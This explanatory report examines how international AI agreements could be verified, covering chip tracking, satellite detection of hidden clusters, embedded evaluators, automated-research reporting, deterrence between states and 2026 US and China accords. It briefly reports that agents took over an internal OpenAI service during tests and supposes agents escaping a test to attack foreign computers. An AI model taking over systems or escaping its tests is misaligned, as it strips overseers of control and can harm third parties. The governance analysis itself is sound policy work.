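Even honest companies have reason to limit inspections, because inspectors who could copy a model's parameters could steal its developer's main asset. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for five families of possible agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the work was done, says an ideal scheme would show that a state is complying while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. One approach, called confidential computing, lets a chip run an agreed test on encrypted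 data and release only the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, but they expect current versions to be hackable.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools treaties need most, including meters inside chips and proofs of what a training run did, are still in research and development. A government that wanted an agreement next year would have to rely mainly on people to verify it.

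### Searching for hidden computers

Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at finding hidden computers. Satellites reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because such sites need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The threshold rests on this one analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But an owner who works to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

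The next table shows how long hidden clusters would need for training runs of different sizes, at the same speed per chip as before.

| Operations in the training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

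Training a dangerous system that takes 10^27 operations requires a cluster of about 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal. Once better algorithms reduce the requirement to 10^26 operations, 10,000 chips can train it in the same time, and at 10^25 operations, 1,000 chips can. Better algorithms therefore force regulators to lower the limit and also make the lower limit harder to enforce. Inspections have to become more frequent too, because a breach that takes 29 days could begin and end between quarterly visits.

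New chips are much easier to track than old ones. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, and three firms supply the memory they need. Governments could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or stop production if tracking failed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing such checks first on existing export controls, though it notes that the checks detect violations but do not stop them.

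That leaves the chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest. Those chips will age, but better algorithms will make them more useful.

### Inspectors and reports inside companies

Counting chips reveals little about how much of a company's research is done by AI or how carefully people supervise it. Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Chan and colleagues add the example of inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

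An embedded evaluator might have questioned OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue in July 2026, after staff had seen agents take over an internal service. But evaluators can miss whatever a company withholds from them, and they see nothing at companies that haven't let them in. Like the company's own staff, they also struggle to judge research that people no longer fully understand. Companies already use embedded evaluators, but with less access than they promised. A company can also ask a voluntary evaluator to leave, because voluntary evaluators lack the legal authority that bank and nuclear inspectors have.

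Chan and colleagues also want governments to require standard reports on automated research. Companies would report what share of research contributions AI makes, how fast their algorithms improve, how they oversee AI systems used internally, and what has gone wrong. They would also report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers, because economists need those figures to estimate r. Such reports could reveal the start of an intelligence explosion while a government still had time to act.

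A company could file a false report, or it could use its own AI to judge how much work AI had led and be wrong without knowing it. Independent audits would reduce both problems. Governments could introduce reporting sooner than new chips, because reporting needs only a law and agreed measures. According to Chan and colleagues, existing rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

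Reports are more useful if they lead to action. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or requiring companies to run some automated research on isolated networks. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre without cutting off all its customers.

### Deterrence between states

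States could also restrain one another without inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation in which each state holds back because its rivals might sabotage any AI project that threatened them. Schmidt is the former Google chief executive who told the hospital story. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say they are analysing a dynamic that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible sabotage ranging from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

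Deterrence depends on what spies can find out. They may notice a huge data centre but miss a new algorithm that makes the same chips ten times as productive. They may also raise false alarms. Suppose that 5% of a rival's large projects are dangerous, and that spies flag 90% of these and 10% of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false, and acting on one could start a war. Inspections would help a government tell true alarms from false ones before it did anything irreversible.

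States can already carry out cyberattacks, so in that sense this mechanism is the closest to ready. But they have not agreed what would provoke an attack, and a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Chan and colleagues urge countries to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding automated research. They also warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive lead could tempt others to strike first. Faster progress leaves governments less time to investigate before they decide whether to attack.

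### What governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord could make companies easier to compare, but it sets no limit on research and covers no Chinese developer.

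The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (or €15 million if that is more) and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. Losing that market would hurt any large company. But the law mainly concerns models that companies offer in Europe, so it gives the EU much less power over a model that an American or Chinese company uses only for its own research.

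The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the first meeting would take place by November. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also promise a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. If agents escaped from a test in one country and attacked computers in the other, a prompt warning might stop the victim from treating the attack as deliberate.

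Before Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, Xi said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

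None of these agreements limits what either country may build. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Baker and colleagues list export controls among the ways to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. The controls give Washington something to offer in a negotiation, but China may see them as evidence that the United States wants an advantage more than safety.

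### Objections to a binding slowdown

An authority that decides who may build advanced AI could abuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows every company except a favoured one. An off switch built into every chip would also be dangerous if a government wanted to silence its opponents. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and inspecting only very large clusters so that ordinary users are left alone. The second protection would become harder to maintain as algorithms improved, because dangerous work would need fewer chips. Doing nothing could also concentrate power. Fist and Khan warn that if progress sped up, a company that kept its best model to itself for a few months could gain a large advantage.

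Delay also means that some people die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a slowdown reply that a catastrophe would destroy all those benefits. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that advanced AI would bring fifty years of equal benefits and that a disaster would cancel all of them. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about two percentage points. This calculation does not account for who is harmed by delay, including people who are dying now and cannot wait. Governments could reduce this harm by exempting medical systems and funding their development, but general research models also help with medicine, so an exemption would not recover all the lost benefits.

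Another objection is that secret developers would carry on after honest ones stopped. A hidden project would have far fewer chips than an open one, and could not sell its products or recruit freely. A very strict limit makes the problem worse, because a secret team with 10,000 chips could exceed 10^24 operations in three days and overtake everyone who obeyed. A looser limit would let law-abiding developers stay ahead and build defences, but it would also let them get closer to the danger. The right level therefore depends on how well inspectors can find hidden clusters.

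Some people would rather spread AI widely and invest in defences than restrict it. If many people and companies have capable systems, no single one can easily dominate, and defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Chan and colleagues accept that wider access could help preserve checks on power, and that defence might keep pace with attack in computer security. They are less hopeful about biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to make and administer each dose of a vaccine. Baker and colleagues agree that no limit on compute can last forever and that defences will eventually have to take over. They think verification would give defenders time to use the newest abilities before those abilities spread. A country that relied on spreading AI widely from the start would need vaccines and protective equipment ready before an open-weight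 model could help design a virus, because nobody could recall the model once it was released.
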